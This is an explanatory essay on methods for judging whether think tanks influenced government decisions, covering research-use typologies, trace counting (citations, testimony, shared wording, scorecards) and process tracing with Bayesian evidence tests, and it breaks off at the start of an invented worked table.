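# Measuring whether technology policy think tanks changed government decisions

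## What it means for a think tank to change a government decision

A think tank is an organisation outside the normal chain of government that produces research and advice to inform policy. *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective* (Stone and Ladi, 2017) cites a rough count of 6,500 worldwide, most of them small. Some of the best known have spent decades on technologies that governments want to develop or control, including nuclear weapons, computer networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They publish reports and brief officials, and many tell their funders that this work changed what a government did. Since the 1970s, political scientists and evaluators (people who assess whether programmes work) have tried to find out how often research changes policy and how to tell when it has.

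A recent example illustrates the difficulty. At a 2025 conference on impact held by On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies the sector, Mavis Owusu-Gyamfi of the African Center for Economic Transformation described the Amplifying African Voices Initiative, a coalition that had grown from 11 think tanks to 25. According to On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact* (2025), the coalition "successfully influenced" several policy forums, and the examples include Britain's global liquidity proposal.

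The claim that the coalition "influenced" Britain's proposal could mean that without the coalition Britain would have made no proposal, made the same one a year or two later, or made one on the same day with different terms. Testing the first reading requires evidence of what British officials had planned before they met the coalition, the second requires their timetable, and the third requires the earlier drafts. "Influenced" could also mean only that officials listened to the coalition and then did what they had always intended.

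A complete influence claim includes an act, the organisation that performed it, and a government decision that the act caused, hastened or altered. The African claim includes the organisation and one decision, but the act is only a general effort to align messages and coordinate meetings. The other example in the same sentence, the International Monetary Fund's Sovereign Debt Roundtable, is a forum, not a decision.

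Here, a decision means a dated act of government, such as a law, rule, order, budget line or treaty. Dates make claims of influence testable, but this definition leaves out decisions that have no clear date. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who did much of the early work on how governments use research, observed that a surprising number of decisions are of this kind. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, she said such decisions "accrete". Many offices take small steps that each close off some options, and the resulting line of action looks like a decision only in retrospect. A think tank may well affect such a decision, but it will struggle to show when.

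The counterfactual is what would have happened if the organisation had not acted. Nobody can observe it, so everyone who claims influence relies on an estimate of it, usually unstated. A rival explanation is another cause that could have produced the same decision, such as a crisis, an election, or a plan officials already had.

Attribution means saying how much of a decision one organisation caused. Contribution is the more modest finding that the organisation was one of several causes, whose shares are left undetermined. Researchers disagree about whether attribution is possible in policy work. John Mayne, an evaluation theorist, built his method of contribution analysis around causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own, which he thought described the role of many programmes. If any one of the African coalition's 25 members had not taken part, for example, the British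 proposal would probably have come out the same. Under a strict removal test, no member would get any credit, even if the coalition as a whole had changed the text.

How one defines "think tank" also affects how one reads a claim of influence. Stone and Ladi found no settled definition. The Anglo-American tradition treats think tanks as part of civil society, while in China many are semi-governmental and in Germany the main parties have their own foundations. RAND, an American institute, grew through government contracts. When a government has commissioned the study, its officials may already have been leaning towards the answer, and this is the first rival explanation to consider.

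### From report to effect

Several steps lie between a report and any change in people's lives. The organisation produces an output, such as a paper or a briefing. Officials give it attention, take a decision and carry that decision out (implementation), which has some effect in the world. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, describes a similar sequence that evaluators use, running from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to impacts. An organisation's written account of these steps is its theory of change.

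The American drug-prevention programme D.A.R.E. shows how one of these steps can happen without the others. No think tank was central to the case, but Weiss and her colleagues traced it further than most claims of influence can be traced. She described the work to a class, and the class notes are in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. Under D.A.R.E., uniformed police officers visited fifth- or sixth-grade classrooms for an hour a week to teach children to refuse drugs. Between 60 and 80 per cent of school districts ran the programme, and Congress passed a resolution in its favour every year.

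The output was a set of evaluations from several states, in which researchers chose at random who received the programme. They found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers than children who did not. Weiss's team then picked four states with such an evaluation and interviewed officials in four districts in each.

The research got less attention than its quality deserved. Some officials replied, in effect, that no weekly lesson could change what a teenager does five years later, and that they valued the programme because children got to know a police officer. Others trusted anecdotes from their own district. The decision came late, with many districts cutting back or ending D.A.R.E. by the time of the interviews, about eight years after the first evidence. Implementation was also complicated because state law required districts to run some prevention programme,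 so a district that dropped D.A.R.E. had to replace it. The effect on teenage drug use therefore depended on the replacement, which the evaluations of D.A.R.E. did not cover.

If the evaluators had claimed that their work got D.A.R.E. out of schools, they would have had a decent case on timing but a serious rival explanation to answer. Weiss herself said districts dropped the program partly because teenage drug abuse was no longer the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, so they might have lost interest anyway. The study could not settle this because all four of its states had their own evaluations, leaving no comparison group without one. Even a sound claim about the decision would not have supported a claim that fewer teenagers took drugs.

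Other cases fail at different steps between research and decision. *Policy Influence* (Rich, 2009) describes how, in 1971, the Republican Senate aide Paul Weyrich received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, some days after the Senate had voted. The institute had deliberately held back the brief to avoid affecting the vote, so its quality could make no difference to that decision. Weyrich liked the brief, and his frustration helped lead to the founding of the Heritage Foundation, which made informing Congress central to its mission. Damien King, who runs the Caribbean Policy Research Institute in Jamaica, described a failure at a later step to the 2025 conference. A minister enthusiastically endorsed his institute's report but implemented none of its recommendations over the next seven years, so anyone assessing the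 report in the week of the endorsement would have recorded a success.

A policy can also be adopted and carried out without achieving its goal. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as government formally selecting an idea over its competitors. The promoters of D.A.R.E. met that standard across most of the country, and police officers taught the lessons, but the programme failed at its stated purpose. A think tank can likewise be right that it influenced a bad policy, so whether it changed a decision and whether the change did any good are separate questions.

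### Three ways officials use research

Weiss spent much of her career showing that it is unusual for officials to read a report and then act on it, although the chain so far assumes they do. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) set out seven ways of thinking about research use. A later, shorter version of her scheme has become standard, and three of its categories matter most for claims of influence.

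Research sometimes settles a decision because officials apply a finding directly to a problem, which Weiss calls instrumental use. The clearest cases are almost automatic, such as the use of census counts to divide seats in Congress among the states. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats such cases as exceptions. As an indication of their scale, it reports that programmes required to show evidence of effectiveness accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

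More often research slowly changes how officials think, which Weiss called conceptual use or enlightenment. In an early study, she cut 50 studies of mental health to two-page abstracts and asked officials and administrators whether they would rely on the findings if the issue came up. Findings that challenged agency policy scored higher for usefulness, although she had expected people to favour work that agreed with their beliefs. They valued the challenging findings for rethinking a question, but wanted time and consultation before doing anything different. The study measured what people expected to do, not what they did, so it is suggestive at best. It fits what Weiss reported in 1987 from research on the subject generally, which was that one study rarely alters the programme it examined, but decision makers strongly believe that ideas from research influence them.

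Weiss warned that ideas spread through enlightenment are often partial, oversimplified or wrong, and that the process may come to look like "endarkenment".

The remaining use is tactical, as when an official cites research to defend a position or commissions a study to put off acting. Other scholars distinguish a symbolic use, in which an organisation gathers information only to persuade others of a conclusion it has already reached. Weiss found this kind of use common in Congress, where politicians mostly turned to research to support positions they already held. Slow enlightenment was rarer there than in the bureaucracy, partly because members of Congress had only about ten minutes a day for reading. Stone and Ladi write that governments may employ think tanks to lend intellectual legitimacy to a policy already chosen.

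These uses differ in what would have happened without the report. If the research settled the decision, the decision would have been different. If it changed how officials think, removing one report would probably have changed little, because the effect came from many people's work over years. If an official used it to justify a decision already made, the decision would have been the same, perhaps with a different source cited. A citation in a government document is compatible with any of these uses, which is the main reason to be careful about treating citations as evidence of influence.

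The categories are hard to separate in practice. The National Research Council noted that outsiders cannot see into officials' thinking, and that officials themselves probably cannot draw sharp lines between one use and another. It also partly defended tactical use, because once one side argues from evidence, the other finds it harder to leave that evidence unanswered, and over time more of the argument is about evidence. That seems right, but it would make a cited report useful to public debate without making it a cause of the decision.

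### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of when policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Multiple streams analysis* gives a clear account of it (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently, rejecting the idea that a government notices a problem, lists solutions and picks the best. In one stream, problems compete for attention. In another, specialists develop solutions slowly, circulating papers and revising proposals until other specialists find them workable and affordable. The third is politics, which consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of power in the legislature. Major change becomes possible when all three meet, in a short period that Kingdon called a policy window, though most windows close before anyone uses them.

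Think tanks do most of their work in the second stream, where, in Kingdon's phrase, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A think tank that had a workable draft ready when the window opened may have shaped the decision a good deal without helping to open the window. It would have a stronger claim to have influenced the form of the decision than to have caused a decision to be made. Kingdon's theory also gives a reason to be sceptical when many groups claim influence over a big bill. When major legislation looks likely to pass, interested groups hurry to attach their favourite proposals to it, so dozens of organisations can claim a part in a single law.

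The theory is weak as a test because it can fit almost any decision after the event. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the criticism that researchers use the theory's terms without agreeing on definitions or measuring them consistently. The terms are widely used, and they count 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. The theory helps generate rival explanations, but calling a moment a policy window does not show who made use of it.

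### Why the question is hard

A government decision has many causes. Siar concludes that experiments, the usual way to isolate one cause, do not suit studies of policy influence because researchers cannot establish an acceptable counterfactual. A think tank may recommend an idea for years before a government adopts it for other reasons, such as expediency or similar moves by other countries.

Much of the advice is also private. Think tanks host off-the-record meetings between officials and experts, and an organisation that wants more invitations has reason not to publicise what it heard there. A quarter of the staff at IPEA, the Brazilian government's institute for applied economic research, are on secondment to ministries. Stone and Ladi think that people trained by think tanks have more lasting influence inside government than the papers think tanks publish. An analyst who leaves a think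 tank for a ministry and drafts a rule there may be the think tank's strongest case of influence, but there will be no citation as evidence.

Research can also take years to influence policy. Siar cites an average of 17 years for research findings to reach policy and practice. That figure comes from medical research and may not hold for security or technology policy, but even a third of that time would outlast most grants. A funder who asks for results after two years will tend to get evidence of attention, because that is the evidence available by then.

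Nearly everyone in a position to judge whether a think tank changed a decision benefits from saying that it did. In On Think Tanks' 2025 survey, 70 per cent of the participating think tanks claimed direct policy influence. Stone and Ladi judge that relatively few make key contributions to decisions, and they cite a 2004 survey in which many of the European decision makers, journalists and academics who responded criticised think tanks for lack of impact. Both findings could be accurate if most of the influence is slight, but the 70 per cent is self-reported, and think tanks compete for money partly on their record of influence. Foundations have a similar interest, since a grantee's success is also evidence that the foundation chose well. Officials can benefit too, because, as Weiss pointed out, policymakers who cite studies and call in experts look rational to their colleagues and the public.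 A minister who credits a think tank's report may be describing what happened, or may have already made the choice and prefer not to say so.

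## Counting traces of influence

The people best placed to judge a claim of influence usually gain from endorsing it, so evaluators have looked for signs of possible influence that outsiders can check. These signs, called traces, include citations in committee reports, invitations to testify, and phrases that appear first in a proposal and later in a law. Counting traces costs little and gives an organisation a number for its annual report, but every kind of trace can appear even when the organisation changed nothing.

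*Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023) reports on interviews with staff at 16 think tanks in 14 countries, including Brookings, the International Crisis Group and Ecuador's Grupo FARO. None of the interviewees claimed to have a measurement system that was useful in every respect, and most doubted at least some of the figures their own organisations tracked. Most commonly, the think tanks monitored website visits, downloads and social media followers. Only one had ever paid an outside evaluator, and it had done so once. Interviewees partly blamed funders, who ask for numbers and so tend to get publication counts, which are easier to supply than proof of an effect.

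The sample is small and leaves out think tanks inside governments and in fully autocratic countries. Both authors also work at a think tank, the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, and acknowledge that they assume think tanks can do good. But people who depend on grants have no obvious reason to understate how well they measure their own success, so their doubts deserve some weight.

### Media and web profile

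The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that works on poverty and aid, made a careful attempt to turn publicity into a score. Roodman and Clark (2012), in *Envelope, Please*, gathered figures on the public profile of American think tanks, and two months later they combined them into an index. According to Clark (2013), in *Cato Tops New CGD Index of Think Tank Profile*, the index covers social media followers, web traffic, links from other sites, media mentions and scholarly citations. Each indicator was scaled so that the average think tank scored 5 and one with twice the average scored 10, and the five scores were then averaged. A second version divided every figure by the organisation's annual spending, because a donor with $100,000 to give cares more about what a dollar buys than about size.

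The Center for Global Development (2015) repeated the exercise, mostly with data from 2014. Brookings came first of 18 American think tanks on the unadjusted index. After the adjustment for budget, the Pew Research Center came first, with 500 media mentions for every million dollars it spent. Pew surveys public opinion and takes no positions on policy, so it had no proposals for a government to adopt. RAND had about 15 mentions per million dollars and came last overall. But RAND does much of its work under contract to government, and officials who commission a study do not need media coverage to learn about it.

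The Center defends the index by arguing that governments cannot adopt ideas that nobody has noticed, a point it takes from Clark and Roodman's *Measuring Think Tank Performance* (2013). That is true, but often only a few officials need to notice an idea, and the index counts attention from everybody. One of Bressan and Hoxtell's interviewees described a two-year project whose recommendations found few readers on publication. The incoming Biden administration later adopted them as part of its governing platform. This is the think tank's own account, and a platform is not yet a decision, but a count of downloads would not have revealed the adoption.

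Profile can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with an organisation's work. People seldom unfollow an account, and one viral post can add thousands of followers even if it embarrasses the organisation. Media mentions rose between 2012 and 2014 for all 36 think tanks the Center compared, and the median for the American ones went from 1,701 to 4,063, possibly because there were more digital news outlets. An American think tank that told its funders its mentions had doubled in those years had probably fallen behind its peers. Scholarly citations depend on a few successes, and eight of the 264 publications that Brookings issued in 2012 earned about two-thirds of its citations.

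Newspapers favour large organisations close to the capital. The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy* summarises Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver's count of mentions of 51 think tanks in six newspapers. In five of the six, Brookings, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute together received at least a third of all mentions. Think tanks that work on state policy received very few, but this doesn't show how much influence they had in state capitals.

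Roodman and Clark warned from the start that their employer, the Center for Global Development, lacked the independence to rank its rivals, and that an index of publicity would favour organisations that seek it, including their own. The index was meant to replace the opinions of people with a stake in the results, but within six months the Center was using it to promote itself. In July 2013, the Center's president announced in *Bragging by the President* (2013) that it had ranked second to the Cato Institute among 23 international development think tanks, after adjusting for spending.

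### Surveys of reputation

For years the best-known ranking of think tanks was a survey, the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2011 some 1,500 people nominated more than 5,300 think tanks. Nearly 800 advisers on 30 virtual panels then ranked them by region, by field and in special categories such as impact on public policy. David Roodman, who had been one of the voters, admitted that he relied mainly on which think tanks he had heard of. If many others did the same, the survey measured fame, and Brookings was bound to do well. Enrique Mendizabal, who founded On Think Tanks, wrote there that the ranking confuses visibility with influence.

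Clark compared the survey with the profile index and found a poor match. Cato was first in profile per dollar and 14th in the 2011 survey. The panels' ranking for best use of the media was only weakly related to media mentions per dollar. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had asked the panellists to adjust for budgets. Still, a panel ought to be able to judge how often a think tank appears in the press, and if it misjudges that, there is little reason to trust its opinion on policy impact.

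For a book on think tanks, Andrew Rich surveyed congressional staff and journalists in 1993 and 1997 and conducted 135 in-depth interviews with officials at think tanks and at the organisations that use or fund their work. He asked about influence and credibility separately in the surveys, which is useful because an organisation can be prominent in a debate without being trusted. Rich argues that many newer think tanks have undermined the credibility of experts in general among public officials, because their ideologies are known and they aggressively seek a high profile.

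A congressional aide's rating of a think tank is better evidence than a distant panellist's, but it is still an impression of the whole organisation. A claim of influence is about one decision, and the aide may not know who advised the agency that made it.

Think tanks' ratings of their own influence are even less informative. In the survey behind On Think Tanks' *Rethinking the role and strategies of think tanks* (2024), 23 per cent of respondents reported no direct influence on policy in the previous five years or did not know. Among think tanks in autocracies and electoral autocracies, 28 per cent reported none. Outsiders have much less access to policymaking in those countries, so one would expect a wider gap if the answers tracked real influence, although the think tanks able to operate there may be the ones close to the government.

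### Citations in government documents

A citation in an official document is at least evidence that somebody in or near government had access to the work. Researchers can now count these citations in bulk using Overton, a database of policy documents and their references. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) used about 2 million American documents published from 1998 to 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations.

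One study divided 81,163 documents cited by government organisations according to whether they drew on at least one scientific publication. Those that did came most often from think tanks, while the rest came most often from other government bodies. This pattern held across policy areas and over time, and was strongest in Congress. Officials therefore use think tanks on a large scale as a route to scientific research.

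Kim and colleagues then used 33,336 documents from House committees and 15,816 from Senate committees to test whether the party in control of a chamber affected which think tanks its committees cited. Committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control, especially in the House. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that citations follow persuasion, because an election changes the majority but not the research. A new majority may be looking for support for what it already wants, or it may be turning in good faith to advisers it trusts. Either way, a think tank whose citations jump after an election should consider whether the election explains the increase before crediting its own work.

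*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) examines the scientific research that congressional committees and think tanks cite, but does not count how often committees cite think tanks. It links 49,345 committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks to the scientific papers in their references. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. The paper also follows the same committees through changes of control, which removes fixed differences between committees. Committees that switched from Republican to Democratic control cited science an average of 196 more times in the next congressional term.

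The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers had citations from both, compared with the 12 to 13 per cent expected if party made no difference. Most papers get a single citation, which can only come from one side, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded those papers. Among papers with two or more citations in Congress, 31.1 per cent had citations from both parties, compared with 58.7 per cent expected by chance. In one matched pair of reports on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. The Urban Institute's sources were largely about who gains from a higher wage, while the Employment Policies Institute's were almost all about jobs.

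Furnas and colleagues say they cannot distinguish substantive citations from tactical ones. Their results are consistent with a good deal of tactical citing, but the same results would appear if each party were honestly asking different questions, as in the minimum wage reports.

Most of the committee meeting documents in this data are hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. When a think tank's own expert testifies and cites a colleague's report, anyone counting think tank references in these documents will record a citation by Congress.

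In this literature, "influence" can also mean something that has little to do with government. Kim and colleagues use the word for a think tank's position in the network of think tanks that cite one another. Left-leaning organisations in that network cite each other roughly ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, so an organisation could score well because its allies cite it, even if no official has read its work.

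### Testimony

Calls to testify before a committee are rarer than citations, and political scientists treat the two as signs of different things. Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, compared how often members of Congress cited each of 133 American think tanks in floor speeches with how often committees called its experts to testify. He placed the think tanks on a left-right scale by averaging scores based on their board members' campaign donations, which he could find for about 65 per cent of the members.

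Lerner reasoned that citing a think tank in a speech requires nothing of a member and signals a position, so members should favour organisations with strong ideologies. Committees need witnesses with visible expertise, so they should prefer more moderate think tanks. He also expected that employing former government staff would greatly improve a think tank's chances of being called to testify but only slightly improve its chances of being cited. He concluded that think tanks choose their ideological positions strategically to maximise their influence. If he is right about the mechanism, adding speech citations and testimony into one total, as annual reports often do, mixes a measure of political usefulness with a measure of perceived expertise.

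Neither shows that anyone changed a bill. Lerner thinks a single piece of testimony will rarely affect whether a law passes or how it is written, because each party calls its own experts and their testimony largely cancels out. In his account, a party that called nobody would be at a serious disadvantage, but one more expert on either side adds very little. On this view, think tank testimony could matter collectively even if no single appearance made a difference, much as with the African coalition's 25 members.

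His sample also includes only think tanks prominent enough to appear in a national directory and the record of Congress, so the results may not hold for smaller ones.

An invitation is good evidence of access, which is easy to mistake for influence. One of Bressan and Hoxtell's interviewees complained of researchers who claim to have influenced a policy just because they were in the room with a policymaker when the decision was made.

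### Shared wording

Text matching goes further, because it can tie a person's words to a particular clause. Lerner applied it to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, and then to four major financial laws from four different Congresses. He used a local alignment algorithm, which searches two documents for closely matching stretches and tolerates a few changed or missing words. It can find a borrowed passage in a long bill even if the rest of the bill is unrelated. He then compared how often the language of different witnesses reappeared in the legislation.

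A match between a witness's testimony and a bill's wording suggests influence only if the testimony came first. Committees often hold hearings on a bill already in draft, and a witness who discusses it will naturally repeat its language. To count as a trace of influence, the wording must be absent from the drafts before the testimony and present in one after it, so researchers need every version and its date. Even then, a match on a stock legal phrase is not evidence of influence, because such phrases recur in thousands of documents.

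The method should work best on model bills, which are complete draft laws that advocacy groups circulate among American state legislatures for sympathetic legislators to introduce. The group publishes the bill under its own name, the text is long and distinctive, and there are fifty legislatures in which to look for copies. If a state law reproduces several pages of a model bill, including its mistakes, the wording almost certainly came from that bill. The copying is much weaker evidence that the group caused the state to legislate. Legislators who had already settled on the policy may have used the draft to save themselves the work of writing one, in which case the group influenced the form of the law and perhaps its timing.

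A lack of matching text is harder to interpret, because legislative drafters turn proposals into statutory language and agency lawyers rewrite what outsiders send them. A rule can adopt a think tank's entire idea without copying any of its sentences.

### Scorecards

To make a scorecard, an organisation marks each of its recommendations as adopted or not adopted by the government and reports the share adopted. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to recommend cybersecurity policy, has published a well-known one. Bressan and Hoxtell describe a similar but less formal method at a think tank that chose "equity" as its goal for five years. Its staff wrote a proposal, refined it with outside experts, sent it to officials and the media, and then recorded when the people they had targeted acted in line with the proposal.

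A government decision can be in line with a think tank's recommendation without having resulted from it. In an invented example, an organisation publishes 40 recommendations. Two years later its staff find that the government has adopted 18 of them, and they report a success rate of 45 per cent. An outsider then checks the 18 and finds that nine were already in pending bills or agency plans when the report came out, and that other organisations had proposed another five first.

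| Invented scorecard | Recommendations | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 40 | 100% |
| Adopted within two years | 18 | 45% |
| Adopted, but already in pending bills or agency plans | 9 | 22.5% |
| Adopted, but first proposed by others | 5 | 12.5% |
| Adopted, with neither explanation available | 4 | 10% |

The corrected figure of 10 per cent is the share of recommendations that were adopted and that neither of the two most obvious rival explanations accounts for. It is more useful than 45 per cent, but it still isn't an estimate of influence. It may be too low, since most pending bills die and the report may have rescued one of the nine. One of the five borrowed ideas may also have gone nowhere until this organisation worked out the details. On the other hand, officials may have thought of the remaining four themselves, which would make the figure too high. Going further means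 investigating recommendations one at a time.

The headline figure also depends on choices that readers rarely see. If the government had partly adopted ten of the other 22 recommendations and the staff counted these, the same report would score 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent. If they split one adopted recommendation into four, the original score would rise from 45 to 49 per cent (21 out of 43). A request for a study counts as much as a request for a new agency. The surest way to score high is to recommend what an agency already plans to do, so an organisation that cares about its score has a reason to avoid new or difficult proposals.

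It also matters who assigns the ratings. In Bressan and Hoxtell's study, one organisation that works to end violent conflicts has its staff rate each publication or meeting on whether it gave decision makers new knowledge, changed their attitude or led them to act. This scale is better than one that records only whether a recommendation was adopted, because it includes a stage before the decision. But the staff are rating their own activities, and the team acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

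Most of these faults would be easier to fix if organisations collected the evidence at the time. It is fairly easy to establish on the day of publication whether a recommendation was already in somebody's plans, but it may be impossible five years later, after the officials have moved on.

### Common sources and private advice

A government decision can closely match an earlier think tank report without having been influenced by it, which is a problem for measures based on citations, shared wording or scorecards. The think tank and the ministry may have taken the same idea from a technical standard, a bill that failed in an earlier session, or a small circle of specialists who advise them both. Officials may also have described their plans to outside experts, who then published them as recommendations. The overlap between RAND testimony and President Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence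 could have explanations of this kind. Counting more matches does not help, since a single shared source can produce many of them.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a lack of traces that an organisation had no influence. Officials who take advice in confidence do not cite it, and the conflict organisation has not settled how to enter confidential meetings in its own database. In some countries think tanks avoid being seen with officials because they could lose their reputation for independence. Roodman and Clark, whose index gives higher scores for publicity, accept that some think tanks succeed by avoiding it and concentrating on small but powerful audiences such as legislators.

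Bressan and Hoxtell conclude that their interviewees had direct evidence of influence only when an official told them their research had shaped a decision. Such evidence relies on testimony from people with a stake in the answer, which counting was supposed to replace.

The two mistakes tend to affect different organisations. A think tank that publishes widely and takes up proposals already in circulation will have matches that do not reflect its influence, while one that advises a few officials in private will have hardly any matches. Ranking the two by their traces could put them in the wrong order even if every count were accurate.

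## Tracing how a single decision was made

A law can match a think tank's report without having been influenced by it, and an evaluator can usually tell only by reconstructing how officials reached the decision. The main method for this is process tracing, which political scientists used to explain single events, such as the outbreak of the First World War, before evaluators of development aid adopted it in the early 2010s. The evaluator works out what evidence each possible explanation of the decision would have left in files and in people's memories, then looks for it.

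*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group investigated whether a diagnostic report by Bank staff had changed development policy in a middle-income country. Beach and Raimondo do not name the country because the subject was sensitive. The government had also asked a domestic think tank for a report, so the evaluators had to work out whose ideas had ended up in the reforms.

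### The steps

The evaluator first states the claim precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. "The Bank influenced the reforms" is too vague. The group's working claim was that ideas in the Bank's report had helped shape the government's final reform document, a claim about the form of a decision. The group then split this claim into steps, each with an actor, an action and a reason why the next person would respond. In one step, Bank staff discussed drafts with senior officials, who later championed the ideas because they had come to see them as partly their own.

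Tracing every step would take too many resources, so Beach and Raimondo recommend focusing on the few episodes in which someone overcame an obstacle. The first obstacle here was that policymakers saw no general problem with the country's development model. Their interest grew when the country ranked well against its neighbours in Bank data, once the figures included intangible wealth such as skills and institutions.

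Next, the evaluator lists the rival explanations. Growth was slowing and there had been protests, and either might have pushed the government to reform regardless of what the Bank wrote. The domestic think tank had also reached similar conclusions. Rival explanations can be true together, as the political scientist David Collier notes in *2019 Addendum* (2019), an addition to his standard guide to the method. For example, protests may explain why a government acted, and a report may explain what it did. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether each rival, if true, would count against the claim.

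The next step is a timeline, which should begin well before the organisation's first act, because officials' plans may be older than the study. The Bank's evaluators included protests, speeches by the head of state, parliamentary decisions and other organisations' reports in theirs. A timeline takes little effort and can sometimes disprove a claim by itself, for example by showing that a clause credited to a briefing was already in an earlier ministry draft.

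The evaluator then writes down what evidence each explanation predicts. Beach and Raimondo separate evidence that one would "need to find" if the claim were true from evidence that one would "love to find" because nothing else explains it well. If the Bank's ideas had shaped the reforms, the reform document had to overlap with them at least a little. Finding no overlap would therefore have badly damaged the claim, but finding some would have proved little. A distinctive phrase that only the Bank had used beforehand would have strongly supported the claim, though its absence would not have meant much. Rival explanations need predictions too. If officials had planned the reform all along, somebody should be able to produce a memo or a budget request. In the Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015), Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle pass on the advice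 to fix these predictions before collecting data, but they expect evaluators to think of some only afterwards.

Then the evaluator collects documents and interviews people. At first the Bank's evaluators found signs that the domestic think tank had mattered more than the Bank. Using the think tank's older papers as a baseline, they compared the Bank's early drafts with its later ones and with the report the think tank wrote for the government. They noted when each idea first appeared and whether it was kept. Many ideas in the Bank's early drafts were missing from the think tank's earlier work but present in its later report, and Bank staff said they had met its experts about once a month. The think tank could therefore have claimed credit for the reforms in good faith and cited matching text as evidence, even though many of the ideas may have come from the Bank.

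Interviews should include officials who opposed the advice. They have little reason to flatter the think tank, and they are likely to remember which option they preferred and how close it came to being chosen. Their accounts need checking too, since an official who lost an argument may exaggerate outsiders' influence.

Finally, the evaluator grades the claim. Beach and Raimondo use a scale of phrases adapted from a 1968 CIA document, running from "almost certainly not" through "as likely as not" to "almost certainly". They concluded that the Bank's work "very probably" contributed in the way they had described, a probability of about 80 per cent. That may be a little generous. The evaluators worked for the Bank, picked the case as a likely success, and never managed to interview the national officials involved. However, they began as sceptics, and the head of state had cited the Bank in an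 official speech to justify a change of direction, in a country sensitive about outside interference. The speech is good evidence that the country's leadership listened to the Bank, but weaker evidence about what the government would have done without it, a question the national officials could have answered.

Punton and Welle point out that a claim with several steps is only as strong as its weakest one. It is often weaker. In a hypothetical claim with four independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all four happened is about 41 per cent. If one step fails, the evaluator has ruled out only that route, and the organisation may have affected the decision by another.

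### The four tests

Process tracers sort evidence by how sure they would be to find it if the claim were true and how surprising it would be if the claim were false. Combining these properties gives four tests. Punton and Welle illustrate three of them with a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, which Gavin Stedman-Bryce evaluated for the charity Oxfam in 2013. Barbara Befani, who later reworked the evaluation, writes in a 2021 report for the Swedish aid research group EBA that she believes it was the first use of process tracing in development evaluation.

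A straw in the wind is evidence that makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. After the Ghanaian campaign published a report on the national health insurance scheme, civil society groups held many more events calling for free care. That fits the claim that the campaign strengthened their joint advocacy, but other campaigns could have had the same effect. Most citations of think tanks in government documents are evidence of this kind.

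A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does not prove it. Groups had done little coordinated advocacy for free care before the report came out. If they had already been working closely together, the claim that the campaign led them to coordinate would have been hard to defend.

Finding a smoking gun strongly supports a claim, while not finding one weakens it only slightly. The campaign also claimed that its pressure had led the National Health Insurance Authority to change how it counted active members. At an international meeting in Geneva, Ghana's delegation said the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". The authority had at first dismissed the report, so officials had little reason to credit it unless it had influenced them. The statement supports the claim about how the authority counted members, but does not show that the campaign brought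 free health care any closer. A smoking gun also does not rule out other causes, according to a 2014 article on the tests in the newsletter *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*. Punton and Welle advise evaluators to look for such evidence but not to insist on finding it.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Punton and Welle give no example from Ghana, and BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rarely available. In a hypothetical case, a ministry keeps every draft of a rule and logs the source of each change. According to the log, officials rejected a reporting requirement, a think tank sent in a revised version, and the minister reversed the rejection the next day, citing the revision as the reason. Because the log is complete, the think tank's claim of influence would have failed without that entry, and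 no rival explanation accounts for the entry as well.

The labels depend on judgement. Punton and Welle concede that one researcher's straw in the wind may look like a smoking gun to another, so evaluators should show their reasoning. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) offers eight criteria for grading evidence about a single case, which can help evaluators identify exactly where they disagree.

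### Putting numbers on the evidence

The tests use Bayesian reasoning. The evaluator starts with a degree of confidence in the claim and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 20 per cent is one chance for and four against, or odds of 0.25. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false, divides the first figure by the second, and multiplies the odds by the result.

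In the invented example below, a think tank claims that its study led a ministry to put an option into a rule. The evaluator initially gives the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true. The ministry cited the study, a distinctive number from it appeared in a draft after a briefing, and an official then produced evidence that the option predated the study.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Chance if claim true | Chance if claim false | Multiplier | Odds after | Probability after |
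|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
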